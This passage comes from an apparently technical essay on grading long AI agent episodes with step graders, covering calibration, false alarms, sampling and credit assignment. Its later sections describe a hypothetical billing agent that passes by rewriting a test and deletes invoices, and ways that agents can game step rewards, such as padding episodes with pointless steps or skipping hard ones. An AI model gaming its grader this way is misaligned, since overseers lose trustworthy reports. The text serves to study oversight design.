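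The grader's mean score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, even though the episodes and their final results were the same throughout. A well-calibrated grader's mean should have stayed close to the share of episodes that succeeded. Its scores for individual episodes could have moved toward 0 or 1, but the increases and decreases would have roughly cancelled out. The agent in this test fixes about 59% of the bugs, so the mean score was too low at step 10 and far too high at step 100.

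Its predictions also got worse. Yao and colleagues measured them with cross-entropy, which gives each prediction a penalty:

penalty = −ln(probability the grader gave to what actually happened)

The grader's average penalty rose from 0.755 at step 10 to 3.514 at step 100. Answering 0.5 every time would give an average of 0.69, while giving the actual result a 3% chance every time would give about 3.514. By step 100, the grader was assigning very high probabilities of success to episodes that were going to fail.

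This kind of drift would distort any step grade based on a change in the chance of success. The rise from 0.431 to 0.852 adds an average of almost half a percentage point per step, so even a useless step would look like slight progress. The scores can't keep rising at that rate for 3,000 steps because they can't exceed 1, and if they settled near 1, later steps would appear to make no progress.

Comparing attempts at the same point avoids much of the problem. If the grader overrates every attempt at step 60 by the same amount, subtracting the group's average score removes the error. Yao and colleagues used their scores this way to decide which unfinished attempts to continue. With up to 60 steps before the final choice, the agent fixed 67.6% of the bugs, compared with 58.6% when they picked one of eight complete attempts at random. This may work less well on longer tasks, because two attempts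 at the billing task could be doing quite different work at step 1,400.

A grader's results can also change between runs. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only grader on a newer version of the software that runs the model, it flagged 23 of the 100 clean episodes instead of 33, even though the model and the text it read were the same. Developers who compare grades over several months should therefore keep a fixed set of episodes and regrade them after every software update.

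### Thirty false alarms for three mistakes

Suppose a grader catches 90% of mistakes and wrongly flags only 1% of good steps. On the 3,000-step billing episode, with its three serious mistakes, we would expect:

correct flags = 3 × 0.90 = 2.7

false alarms = 2,997 × 0.01 ≈ 30

Only about one flag in twelve would be correct. About 98% of the same grader's flags would be correct on the episodes that Fan and colleagues collected, where about a third of the steps are harmful. The difference comes from how rare mistakes are, so a long episode with many mistakes wouldn't have this problem.

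| Good steps wrongly flagged | False alarms in the billing episode | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 2.7 | 2% |
| 1% | 30 | 2.7 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 2.7 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 2.7 | 90% |

Whether 30 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the flags are used. At the *OSWorld-Pro* rate of 18 minutes per step, a person would need about ten hours to check all 33 flags, compared with 900 hours to grade the whole episode. But if a training algorithm uses the flags directly, it will penalise about eleven good steps for every bad one.

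It is also hard to show that a grader's false-alarm rate is low enough. The step-checking grader at the refund desk raised no false alarms on 100 clean episodes, but Mohammadi calculates that its true rate could be as high as 3.6% per episode. At that rate, if 5% of real episodes contained a fault, only 55% of the grader's flags would be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a grader wrongly flags fewer than one good step in a thousand, a developer would need to test it on about 3,000 steps that people had confirmed were good and get no false alarms.

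A second check could remove most false alarms if its errors were independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would reduce the billing episode's 33 flags to about 2.4 correct and 0.3 false. But repeated runs of one model tend to make the same errors. When Mohammadi ran the step-checking grader three times on each episode and took a majority vote, the cost tripled with no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three runs had flagged the episode. A second check is more likely to help if it uses a different model or different evidence.

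### Good totals from bad grades

A grader can be unreliable on single steps and still rank whole episodes fairly well. Suppose each step's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the error in the average of *T* scores has a standard deviation of:

0.3 ÷ √*T*

Over 3,000 steps, that is about 0.005. The average is therefore very precise, but each step's score is as unreliable as before. The average is enough for a developer choosing between two finished attempts, but it doesn't help a training algorithm decide whether to reward step 1,400.

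Fan and colleagues found a similar contrast on their GAIA research tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on matched 60.2% of the human step labels, compared with 73.8% for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning off. But in the best-of-eight test described earlier, DeepSeek picked a correct answer for 64.2% of questions and Gemini for 58.5%. When DeepSeek judged only the outcome, without marking steps, the figure was 56.6%. The percentages fit a test of 53 questions, so these gaps amount to three or four questions and are weak evidence that DeepSeek was better.

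Averaging step scores cancels errors only when some scores are too high and others too low. A grader that scores every step too high will also score the whole episode too high. If this error grows as the record gets longer, the grader will favour longer attempts.

Random errors can cancel during training too, because the agent takes similar steps in many episodes. Yao and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the random part of the error in a training update shrinks with the square root of the number of groups of attempts, though a consistent bias doesn't shrink. The benefit is greatest for common actions, such as running tests. If the agent deletes the only copy of a file once in a thousand episodes, there may be no other examples to offset one wrong grade.

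### More reasoning and smaller pieces

Letting a model reason for longer before it grades usually helps. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's step accuracy from 78.3% to 81.6%, and its first-error accuracy from 55.0% to 65.8%. Fan and colleagues also found that Gemini's accuracy on the longest quarter of episodes stayed relatively stable when it reasoned, but dropped a lot when it didn't.

Reasoning doesn't always make graders more accurate. On the feasibility grades in *OSWorld-Pro*, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 matched 71.0% of labels, while the chat version matched 74.8%. Some graders overanalyzed correct steps and marked them down for breaking rules that weren't in the task.

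Dividing an episode into subgoals gives the grader less to read at once, and the best *OSWorld-Pro* judge graded subgoal completion almost as well as people did. But in the billing episode, the grader would need some way to carry the rounding rule forward from step 400 to the test at step 2,600.

### Summaries instead of the full record

A running summary is one way to carry information forward. *PRINTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) trains a small process reward model to update a short summary of the agent's findings and plans after each step of a research task. The model then reads the summary, the latest tool output and several possible next steps, and scores each possible step by how much it should improve the chance of a correct answer. The agent takes the step with the highest score.

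Lee and colleagues compared the summary with other ways of showing the grader the episode's history. The table gives the average share of questions the agent answered correctly on the same three sets of tasks.

| History shown to the grader | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No grader | 36.0% |
| Last step | 42.2% |
| Last two steps | 44.1% |
| Last four steps | 39.9% |
| Full record | 39.5% |
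| Summary | 47.2% |

Giving the grader the full record worked worse than giving it only the last two steps, so extra history can distract a grader even when it fits within the model's input limit. But this grader was small and had learned to score steps from summaries, which may have put the other formats at a disadvantage. The test also measured the agent's success, not the accuracy of individual grades.

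Choosing good steps one at a time didn't always produce a good episode. The agent did better with eight candidate steps than with four, but worse with sixteen. The grader kept choosing steps that would resolve some remaining uncertainty, even when a correct answer was already among the candidates. The agent then ran out of steps without answering.

Summaries also keep costs down, because the grader reads roughly the same amount at every step. But a detail lost in one update is gone for good. Suppose each update has a 99.9% chance of keeping the rounding rule from step 400. After 2,200 updates, at step 2,600, the chance that the summary still contains the rule is 0.999²²⁰⁰, or about 11%. At 99.99% per update, it is about 80%. A developer could reduce this risk by storing the task's instructions and specifications outside the summary.

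### Judges that look things up

A judge with tools can search the original record instead of relying on a summary. In *AgentHorizon*, each judge received either the whole recording in one request or a set of files it could search and open. The table shows results on the difficult items.

| Judge | How it read the recording | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
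| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | With tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |

Tools made GPT-5.5 better at both accepting good work and rejecting bad work. They made Qwen slightly better at spotting failures but much more likely to reject successes. The surrounding software also mattered, with Qwen scoring 71.6% inside OpenAI's Codex program and 51.2% inside OpenHands. These comparisons changed several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of being able to look things up.

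GPT-5.5 cost about 40 cents per recording and opened 12 screenshots on average, although a typical recording has about 120 steps. That can be enough to judge the whole task, but a step grader has to read every step. It could read each one briefly and use tools only when a step depends on something earlier.

A grader can also cite its evidence. The reports in *Transect*, Pilditch and colleagues' analysis of a long research run, trace each label to its source in the record. If the billing grader flags step 2,600 and links to the specification at step 400, a reviewer can check the claim in minutes without reading the 2,200 steps in between. Citations make false alarms faster to dismiss, but they don't reveal mistakes the grader never flagged.

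A grader can also cite the right passage and still give the wrong grade. Mohammadi examined the explanations for the 41 invented promises that the step-checking grader missed. By a keyword count, 39 of them discussed the agent's reply, and 11 mentioned the invented sentence itself and accepted it.

### What better models can't fix

Some of these errors, such as missing a pentagon in a long recording, are failures of search and attention that should become less common as models improve. GPT-5.5, the best judge on the difficult *AgentHorizon* items, dates from April 2026 and already has successors. Training on human labels also helps. When Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their labelled episodes, its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Each task appears in five episodes, though, so some of the test tasks may also have been in the training set.

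On short episodes, the best graders may already match the human labels nearly as often as other people do. The original annotators had seen suggestions from three language models, so Fan and colleagues asked a separate group to regrade 100 episodes without the suggestions. This group matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, compared with 81.6% for Gemini 3 Flash on the full set. A more capable model can't do much better unless people first agree on questions such as when a fruitless search counts as useful exploration.

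Missing evidence also limits every model. If the record of the billing episode doesn't show whether the agent deleted the only copy of the invoices, even a better grader would need a fuller record of the environment to grade that step reliably.

Predictions of success are also limited because the result may still be open early in an episode. In a sample of 500 coding episodes, Yao and colleagues found that the agent typically made its first edit at step 22 and first tested its changes at step 28. As a predictor of success, opening the right files early (identified from the known correct fix) scored at most 0.608 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At step 10, even an ideal grader would often have to give a probability near the agent's usual success rate.

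Finally, a grader may lack information about what the user wanted. A company might be glad to have the old invoices deleted, or it might have a legal duty to keep them. Even a cheap grader has a good chance of catching the deletion at step 1,400 if the instructions require keeping the invoices, but without such an instruction, the best available model has to guess whether the deletion was a mistake.

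## Grading only some of the steps

A developer who can't afford 3,000 grades for the billing episode could pay for 150. Those grades would show roughly how good the agent's work was on average, but they would probably miss all three serious mistakes. They would also make a noisy training reward, correct on average but far off for any single step.

### Estimating average quality

Suppose the developer wants to estimate the share of good steps to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the steps are a random sample, the number to grade is:

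steps to grade = 1.96² × share of good steps × share of bad steps ÷ 0.05²

The number of grades needed is largest, at 385, when half the steps are good. It hardly depends on episode length, so 385 grades would also be enough for 30,000 steps. In the billing episode, 385 steps are about 13% of the total, and grading them would take 115 hours of human work at the *OSWorld-Pro* rate, instead of 900 hours for every step.

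Grading only a sample of steps may not reduce the amount a machine grader reads, because it needs context for each step. If it rereads everything up to each of 150 steps sampled from a 3,000-step episode, it reads about 225,000 steps in total, 75 times as many as if it read the whole episode once and marked every step.

People can save effort by grading short runs of neighbouring steps, since they learn the context once per run. But neighbouring steps tend to be good or bad together, so each extra step adds less information:

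effective number of steps = steps graded ÷ (1 + (run length − 1) × correlation)

With runs of ten and a correlation of 0.2, 385 grades are worth only about 140 independent ones.

An accurate average can still be useless for judging the billing episode, where 99.9% of the steps are acceptable. A sample of 385 steps would contain none of the three serious mistakes about 66% of the time. In that case, the developer could conclude only that the episode probably has between zero and 23 bad steps.

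Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, warns that averages hide failures when every step has to be right. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being correct, the average score is 99%, but all 100 are correct only 37% of the time. At 95% per step, all 100 are correct only 0.6% of the time. Grading a sample of steps with a five-point margin of error can't reliably distinguish these two cases. Emadi also used a crude automatic checker to score 50 mathematics solutions written by a language model. Eight had a wrong final answer even though the checker passed at least 80% of their steps, and in six of those eight it passed every step.

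Requiring every step to be correct is too strict for agents, since they often repair their own mistakes. But averaging the step grades is too lenient, because it gives wrongly deleting invoices the same weight as running a redundant search.

### Finding rare mistakes

If the developer grades a random share *f* of the steps and the episode contains *k* bad ones, the chance of including at least one is about:

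1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

| Steps graded | Share of the episode | At least one of the three mistakes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5% | 14% | 0.01% |
| 385 | 13% | 34% | 0.2% |
| 1,500 | 50% | 88% | 13% |
| About 1,900 | 63% | 95% | 25% |
| About 2,950 | 98% | More than 99.9% | 95% |

These figures are for a grader that recognises every bad step it sees. A grader that catches only 90% of them must grade about 70% of the steps to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance of finding one particular mistake, such as the deletion at step 1,400, is at most the share of steps graded.

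Random samples are much better at finding mistakes that affect many later steps. Suppose 50 later steps rely on the misread rounding rule, and the grader would recognise the wrong amounts in any of them. A 5% sample would include at least one of those steps 92% of the time, and the grader could trace the problem back to step 400. The deletion doesn't affect any later steps, because the agent never uses the old invoices again.

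### Using a sample as a training reward

Suppose each step has a probability *f* of being graded, and its grade would be *r*. The training algorithm can give graded steps a reward of *r* ÷ *f* and ungraded steps zero. This method, inverse-probability weighting, leaves the expected reward unchanged:

expected reward = *f* × (*r* ÷ *f*) + (1 − *f*) × 0 = *r*

But it adds noise. The variance is the average of the squared reward minus the square of the average reward:

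added variance = *f* × (*r* ÷ *f*)² − *r*² = *r*² × (1 − *f*) ÷ *f*

With 5% of steps graded, the added variance is 19*r*². If the correct grade for the deletion is −1, it gets −20 one time in 20 and zero otherwise. The average is right, but the standard deviation is about 4.4. The agent would have to make the same mistake 19 times to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 1, which is as large as the penalty.

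Comparing whole attempts by their total reward doesn't solve the problem, because sampling noise hides the effect of a few bad steps. With grades of +1 and −1, the sampling noise in the total for 3,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 239, while three bad steps lower the total by 6.

A developer can remove most of this noise by starting with a guess, *g*, for every step and using the sampled grades to correct it. Ungraded steps get *g*, and graded steps get *g* + (*r* − *g*) ÷ *f*. The expected reward is still *r*, but the variance is now:

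(*r* − *g*)² × (1 − *f*) ÷ *f*

If the guess is +1 everywhere, the 2,997 good steps have no noise, and the standard deviation of the total falls from 239 to about 15. But the noise on the three bad steps doubles. The deletion now gets +1 nineteen times out of 20 and −39 the other time. If the training algorithm caps large rewards to keep training stable, it will shrink the −39 and leave the agent with a reward for deleting invoices. A cheap machine grader could supply better guesses, but the noise would then be on the steps it got wrong, where the developer most needs a correction.

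Weighting works only if every step has some chance of being graded. Suppose the developer always grades steps 20, 40, 60 and so on. The steps in between have an *f* of zero, so they have no grades to scale up. If a harmful shortcut at one of them raises the final result by 0.5, the agent gains 0.5. With random grading and weighting, a penalty of 1 for the shortcut would leave the agent with an average loss of 0.5 instead, however small the sample.

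An agent can develop bad habits in ungraded steps without knowing the rule for choosing which steps to grade. Training reinforces whatever earns more reward, so if the rule always skips a recognisable kind of step, training won't penalise bad habits in those steps. Choosing the steps at random after the episode has ended avoids this, because the agent's actions can't depend on a choice that hasn't been made yet.

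### How quickly the trail goes cold

A training algorithm can evaluate the agent's actions between two graded steps only by their effect on a later result. Emadi's main theorem is about how quickly that effect can fade.

In a simple model, an agent's work is always either on track or off track. A bad step makes it more likely to be off track, and at each later step there is a small chance that the work switches from one state to the other. After enough steps, an agent that started badly is almost as likely to be on track as one that started well, so the final result contains almost no information about the start.

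Emadi measures how far apart the two cases are with the chi-squared divergence. This number is zero when all outcomes are equally likely in both cases, and it rises as the cases become easier to tell apart. Call its value just after the step Δ². Each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the difference, so after *d* more steps:

difference in the final result ≤ η^*d* × Δ²

In the on-track/off-track example, η is (1 − 2*p*)², where *p* is the chance of switching at each step. η is about 0.85 when *p* is 4% and about 0.90 when *p* is 2.6%.

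The smaller the difference, the more episodes it takes to detect. With *n* episodes, the difference has to be at least roughly 1/*n*. Solving for *d* gives the greatest distance at which the final result can still be informative, which Emadi calls the critical horizon:

critical horizon ≈ ln(*n* × Δ²) ÷ ln(1 ÷ η)

Emadi's example is a semiconductor production line with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and a Δ² of 0.2. The critical horizon is about 47 stages if η is 0.85 and about 72 if η is 0.90. Doubling the number of wafers adds only 6.6 stages when η is 0.90, so more data is a poor substitute for an earlier check.

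Emadi concludes that testing only the finished wafers is enough when the horizon is 72 steps. The proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only that steps beyond the horizon can't be judged reliably, not that every step within it can. In a simulation where the formula gave a horizon of 26 steps, accuracy had already fallen to chance at about 23 steps.

### Where to put the checks

An intermediate check can catch a mistake whose traces would disappear before the end of the episode. If a 3,000-step episode has a check at step 300, a mistake at step 250 has to leave a trace for only 50 steps instead of 2,750.

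If the trace fades at the same rate throughout, the hardest step to judge is the one at the start of the longest gap between checks. With *m* checks, the episode has *m* + 1 gaps, and the longest is at least as long as the average. Even spacing makes all the gaps equal, so it keeps the longest gap as short as possible. With the numbers from the semiconductor example, the billing episode would need at least 41 evenly spaced checks at an η of 0.90 and 64 at 0.85.

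When information fades unevenly, Emadi's rule places each check as late as possible before the accumulated loss exceeds the limit the data allows. In an example with 50 customer contacts, information fades quickly over the first few and slowly after that, and the only check needed is at contact 16.

Longer episodes need more checks. If the developer lets the number of training episodes grow as a fixed power of the episode's length, *H*, the gaps between checks can grow only in proportion to ln *H*. The number of checks must therefore grow at least in proportion to *H* ÷ ln *H*. Going from 150 steps to 3,000 would take about 12.5 times as many checks, or 20 times as many if the number of training episodes stays fixed.

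Forty-one random step grades can't replace 41 of these checks, because each check in Emadi's model examines the state of the work so far. That would reveal a rounding error left over from step 400, whereas a grade on step 450 alone might show only that the agent saved a file correctly.

The checks don't have to be perfect. In the on-track/off-track example, a checker that is randomly wrong 10% of the time shortens the allowable gap from 72 steps to about 68. A checker that always misses the same kind of mistake is a bigger problem, because more checks of the same kind will miss it too.

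### Do real agents lose the trail this fast?

Emadi tested the rate of fading only in artificial chains with a known η, so nobody can yet estimate it reliably for a coding agent. The billing episode suggests that it varies greatly from one mistake to another.

After the agent writes the wrong rounding rule into the software, the rule stays there until something changes it. With the same 10,000 episodes and Δ² of 0.2, the critical horizon would cover the remaining 2,600 steps only if η were at least 0.997. In the two-state example, the state would have to switch less than once in about 1,400 steps. This is plausible for an error in a file that the agent rarely edits, but much less plausible for a poor plan that it revises every few minutes.

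Emadi's formula can't help with the other two mistakes at any distance, because the deletion doesn't affect the final result and the rewritten test affects it misleadingly.

The model also assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. An agent that rereads an old message at step 2,500 can bring back information that seemed to have vanished. A developer could include the whole record in the state to allow for this, but then two episodes would almost never share a state, which would make the rate of fading very hard to estimate.

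### The case for relying on outcomes

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) seem to contradict Emadi in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is not much harder than learning from step grades. It may take more episodes, by a factor of some power of the episode's length, but the number doesn't grow exponentially.

Their algorithm looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then trains the agent on them as if someone had graded every step. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that list the items but show only the total. In principle, the sums could match even if one step's reward is too high and another's is too low. But if many episodes pass through the same situation after different beginnings and go on to different endings, the algorithm can separate the rewards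 earned before that situation from those earned after it.

The method requires the recorded episodes to include every situation and action that the improved agent would encounter, and to include them reasonably often. Jia and colleagues call this condition state-action coverage. A warehouse robot might meet it because it keeps returning to the same places.

Language model agents generally don't meet this condition. An agent's situation includes everything it has read and written so far, so two long episodes almost never reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage then has to hold for entire episodes, which is far more demanding. Suppose the improved agent is 10% more likely than the old one to take each action in a good 100-step episode. It is then 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as likely to produce the whole episode, so the old agent's records may not contain anything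 like it. According to Emadi, the two results don't conflict because this ratio grows with episode length.

The number of episodes needed to learn from outcomes also depends on how step rewards combine into the outcome. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that when the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, learning from outcomes takes an extra factor of *H* in episodes, or about 3,000 times as many for a 3,000-step task. When success requires every step to be right, the number of episodes can grow in proportion to 2^*H*, even with good coverage, which is about a million for 20 steps and a billion for 30. In that case almost every recorded episode fails, and an episode with one mistake gets the same mark as an episode with ten.

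Passing a test suite is closer to an all-or-nothing result than to a sum. But this is a worst case, and an agent that already passes in two of eight attempts has successes to learn from.

A complex reward can make learning from outcomes difficult even in short episodes. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study agents that collect new episodes as they learn. They find that outcomes are often enough, but they also construct a two-step task whose reward is so complex that learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards.

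*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that training a grader on chains of reasoning takes about 6.7 times as many examples with outcome marks as with step marks when the chains have 20 steps, and 21.7 times as many when they have 100. The ratio is *n* ÷ ln *n* for *n* steps, which would be about 375 at 3,000 steps. But each step-graded example would then need 3,000 marks instead of one, so step grading would still take about eight times as many marks overall. It may still be worthwhile for agents, because it needs fewer episodes and each one can take hours to run.

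Lightman and colleagues trained small graders for mathematics on 1 to 200 solutions per problem. A larger grader supplied either step marks or outcome marks for the same solutions. Step marks gave better results at every amount of data. Jia and colleagues suspect that such gaps come from the training methods rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes. No one has tested either explanation on long agent episodes.

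### Step rewards hidden in group comparisons

GRPO is a training method that compares several attempts at the same task. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that when attempts begin with exactly the same text, GRPO assigns credit in more detail than the equal credit it appears to give every step in an attempt.

Two of the eight attempts at the billing task pass. Suppose four attempts have identical openings, and both successes are among them. The training algorithm adjusts that opening four times, twice with an advantage of +1.73 and twice with −0.58. The average is about +0.58, so the opening's credit reflects the success rate of the attempts that share it. After the attempts diverge, each step gets only the mark of its own attempt.

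Sullivan and Koller trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with answers of at most 4,096 tokens. In 99.8% of groups of six attempts, at least some attempts shared an opening, though even a few words in common counted. The shared openings grew longer as training went on and the model's answers became more alike.

Long agent episodes probably share much less. Even a different file name, a timestamp in a command's output or a reworded sentence can end the overlap. If two billing attempts diverge at step 5, GRPO gives no hidden step rewards for the remaining 2,995 steps. The hidden rewards that do exist are only averages of final results.

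Developers can create shared openings by saving the environment at chosen points and running several continuations from each. Extra continuations add limited information. In Emadi's test on school mathematics problems, 16 attempts at a problem gave only as much information as about 2.2 independent ones, because their results were correlated. Some of this correlation probably arose because some problems were easy or hard for every attempt, and GRPO removes that effect by subtracting the group average.

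How the developer turns these results into a reward also affects how well the agent learns. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each action by how much it changes expected success leads to the best agent, provided the estimates are accurate. Rewarding the chance of success itself can lead to a worse agent.

### Choosing which steps to grade

Random selection is the safest way to estimate an average because every step has the same known chance of being graded. But almost the whole grading budget then goes to routine steps.

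Grading evenly spaced steps avoids long gaps, and a random starting point keeps the choice unpredictable, but the spacing can line up with a pattern in the work. The three serious mistakes in the billing episode are at steps 400, 1,400 and 2,600, all multiples of 20, so a sample of every 20th step contains either all three or none. The chance of finding any is 5%, compared with 14% for a fully random sample of the same size. Picking one step at random from each block of 20 also gives a 14% chance, and never leaves more than 38 steps in a row ungraded.

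The end of a subgoal is a natural place for the kind of check in Emadi's model, because a grader can inspect the finished part of the work. Machine graders are also much better at judging subgoals than individual steps. But subgoals can be far apart. If one of the billing task's ten subgoals takes 1,000 steps, an extra check in the middle of it is more useful than one anywhere else.

Another approach is to grade the steps that a model is least certain how to grade. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) gives a process reward model several scoring components and looks for disagreement among them. It selects a mathematics solution for labelling if the model is uncertain about any step before the first predicted error. It ignores later steps because it is hard to define what counts as correct after a mistake. In the billing episode, if the model correctly predicted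 that the first error was at step 400, the method would ignore the other two serious mistakes.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) presents a method that ranks the actions after each episode by how unsure the agent is that each was the best available, then requests feedback on the top few. Agents learned faster in most of the tests, which used simulated trainers, small games and a simulator of blood glucose control. The method estimates uncertainty partly by counting how often the agent has tried an action in the same situation, and that count would nearly always be one in a long coding episode.

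Both methods can miss mistakes that the grader makes with high confidence. If it confidently classifies the rewritten test as routine maintenance, it will never refer that step to a person. A developer with a budget of 300 grades could grade the 200 most uncertain steps and a random 100 of the other 2,800. Each of those 2,800 steps would have a 3.6% chance of being graded, and weighting the sampled grades by 1/*f* would keep the expected reward correct.

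Machine screening followed by human review is much better than random sampling at finding rare mistakes. The screener from the previous section catches 90% of bad steps and flags 1% of good ones. A person who reviews its 33 flags has a 90% chance of seeing the deletion, compared with 1.1% for a person who reviews 33 random steps.

Measuring what the screener misses is much harder. On average, the roughly 2,970 unflagged steps contain 0.3 serious mistakes, or about one in 10,000. If people graded 150 unflagged steps from each of 100 similar episodes, they would expect to find one or two. Planting known mistakes would be a cheaper test.

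People who review flagged steps also need a reason to check them carefully. Yin and colleagues point out that methods for choosing uncertain items usually assume reliable labels. They plant errors to encourage careful checking, and they jointly choose the share of planted errors and the items to review under one budget. In their experiments, this gave more accurate estimates for the money than either method alone.

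### Searching for the first error

A grader can use binary search to find an error. It checks the middle of the episode, keeps the half where the error must have started, and repeats. For 3,000 steps, this takes about 12 checks, since 2¹² is 4,096.

The search works only if a check can detect whether anything has gone wrong so far, and if it would still detect the error at every later step. The rounding error could meet both conditions. A developer could restore the software as it was at step 1,500 and run a correct rounding test, which would fail. The same test would fail at step 750 and pass at step 375, and a few more checks would lead to step 400. The search would also work for the missing invoices, as long as someone thought to check for the folder.

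The search can go wrong if the agent repairs a mistake and later makes another, or if the software doesn't run at some points in between. It is also sensitive to grading errors. If each check is right 90% of the time, the chance that all 12 are right is 28%.

Language models often have to search the written record without running such a test. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of prompting a model to find the step that caused a failure. The table gives the share of episodes where each method found the right step.

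| Test set | Model | Whole record at once | One step at a time | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built agents | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 20.6% | 22.2% |
| Who&When, automatically built agents | Qwen3.5-9B | 17.5% | 10.6% | 2.7% |
| CORRECT-Error | GPT-4o | 28.4% | 44.5% | 9.7% |
| CORRECT-Error | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.5% | 31.2% | 59.9% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | GPT-4o | 16.3% | 14.0% | 9.3% |
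| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% | 14.7% | 0.8% |

Binary search was the best of the three in two rows and the worst in the other four. The models tested are older or smaller, so their low scores are weak evidence about the best current graders, but such erratic results suggest that the method itself is unreliable here. One likely reason is that the consequences of an error often look worse than the error. In one episode, the agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent later steps trying to recover. A model that looks for the most obvious trouble will choose the later half and discard the half that contains the original error.

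Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' own method, SOAP, scores how suspicious each step is, then passes part of that score back to the earlier steps it drew on. With Qwen3.5-9B, it found the faulty step in 23% to 62% of episodes, depending on the test set. SOAP has to process every step, so it lacks the main advantage of binary search.

### Comparisons at equal cost

No published experiment appears to compare these selection rules at equal cost on long agent episodes. Emadi made the most direct comparison, in a simulated process with 20 steps and three checks. The worst-case error was 0.41 with even spacing, 0.69 with one random arrangement, and 0.77 when the checks were all early or all late. The simulation used the same rate of fading at every step, and Emadi had already proved that even spacing is best under that condition.

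Researchers could run a more realistic comparison without paying for new labels, because the *OSWorld-Pro* dataset already has a human grade for every step. They could hide those grades, use each rule to choose the same number to reveal, and measure how well the revealed grades estimate the average and how many harmful steps they identify. Testing the sampled grades as a training reward would require new training runs. The dataset's episodes are also far shorter than the billing episode, so the comparison would not show which rule works best at 3,000 steps.

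## What happens when an agent is trained against a cheap step grader

A developer can tolerate an imperfect grader when using step marks only to compare finished episodes. If the same marks become a training reward, the grader's mistakes change how the agent behaves. Suppose the grader for the billing task approves every rerun of the tests, useful or not. In a comparison, it slightly overrates agents that rerun tests often, but training on its marks teaches the agent to rerun tests whether or not that helps.

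### A second target

Agents can exploit outcome grading too, as the billing agent did when it passed by rewriting a test. The argument against cheap step grading is that it gives the agent a second measure to exploit.

A step grader is a proxy for the quality of a step, because it judges from the record, and a bad step can leave a good record. Its mistakes are also systematic, so they don't cancel out over many episodes as random ones tend to. Mohammadi's refund-desk grader, for example, kept missing invented promises.

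When the grader wrongly rewards an action, the training algorithm makes that action more common, even if the agent took it for unrelated reasons and doesn't know about the grader's mistake. Longer episodes provide more chances for this to happen. Suppose the agent takes a wrongly rewarded kind of action once in 10,000 steps. It would take that action about three times in 1,000 episodes of 30 steps, but about 300 times in 1,000 episodes of 3,000 steps.

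Length also increases the amount of reward at stake. Suppose success is worth 1 and the grader gives every step an undeserved 0.01. Over 3,000 steps:

undeserved reward = 3,000 × 0.01 = 30

Suppose a step grader mistakenly adds 0.01 to the reward at every step, and success earns a reward of 1. An agent that fails after 3,000 steps would collect 30, while one that succeeds after 1,000 steps would collect 11. Over 30 steps, the error adds up to only 0.3, so success is still worth more.

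GRPO removes some of this effect because it compares attempts at the same task. If all eight attempts take 3,000 steps, each gets the same extra reward of 30, and the comparison cancels it. But if one attempt takes 2,500 steps and another takes 3,500, the longer one gets 10 more than the shorter one, which is ten times the reward for success.

A developer can average the step marks instead of adding them. The undeserved reward is then 0.01 regardless of episode length, far less than the reward for success. But averaging also means a single mistake carries almost no penalty. With marks of +1 and −1, deleting the invoices lowers the average over 3,000 steps by less than 0.001.

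Averaging also rewards the agent for adding easy steps. If 60 of an agent's 300 steps are bad, 80% are good. Adding 300 pointless file reads that the grader approves raises this to 90%, although the agent has made the same 60 mistakes. The agent can also raise its average by skipping difficult but necessary steps that the grader tends to mark down.

How much this matters depends on how the developer combines the two rewards. If the developer adds them, the agent can gain by fooling either grader, but if a step earns credit only when the outcome is also good, the agent has to satisfy both. A step grader that recognised the rewritten test would make the outcome reward harder to exploit. The argument doesn't prove that step grading makes exploitation worse overall, and we need experiments to find out whether it does.

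### A video editor that didn't finish

In the most detailed of these experiments, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B was trained on 716 movie-trailer editing tasks and tested on 81 tasks from six other films. The tasks followed the stages of an editor's work: choosing, ordering and trimming shots, and adding sound and transitions. The last stage, called Fine Cut, took the untrained model 87 turns on average, compared with 15 to 22 for the others. Each attempt had a limit of 100 turns.

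The researchers compared four training schemes, each lasting 50 updates:

- **Outcome only:** GRPO with a reward for the finished edit.
- **Fixed weight:** the same outcome reward, plus step marks with a weight of 0.5 throughout.
- **Decayed weight:** the same combination, but with the weight falling to zero between updates 20 and 30.
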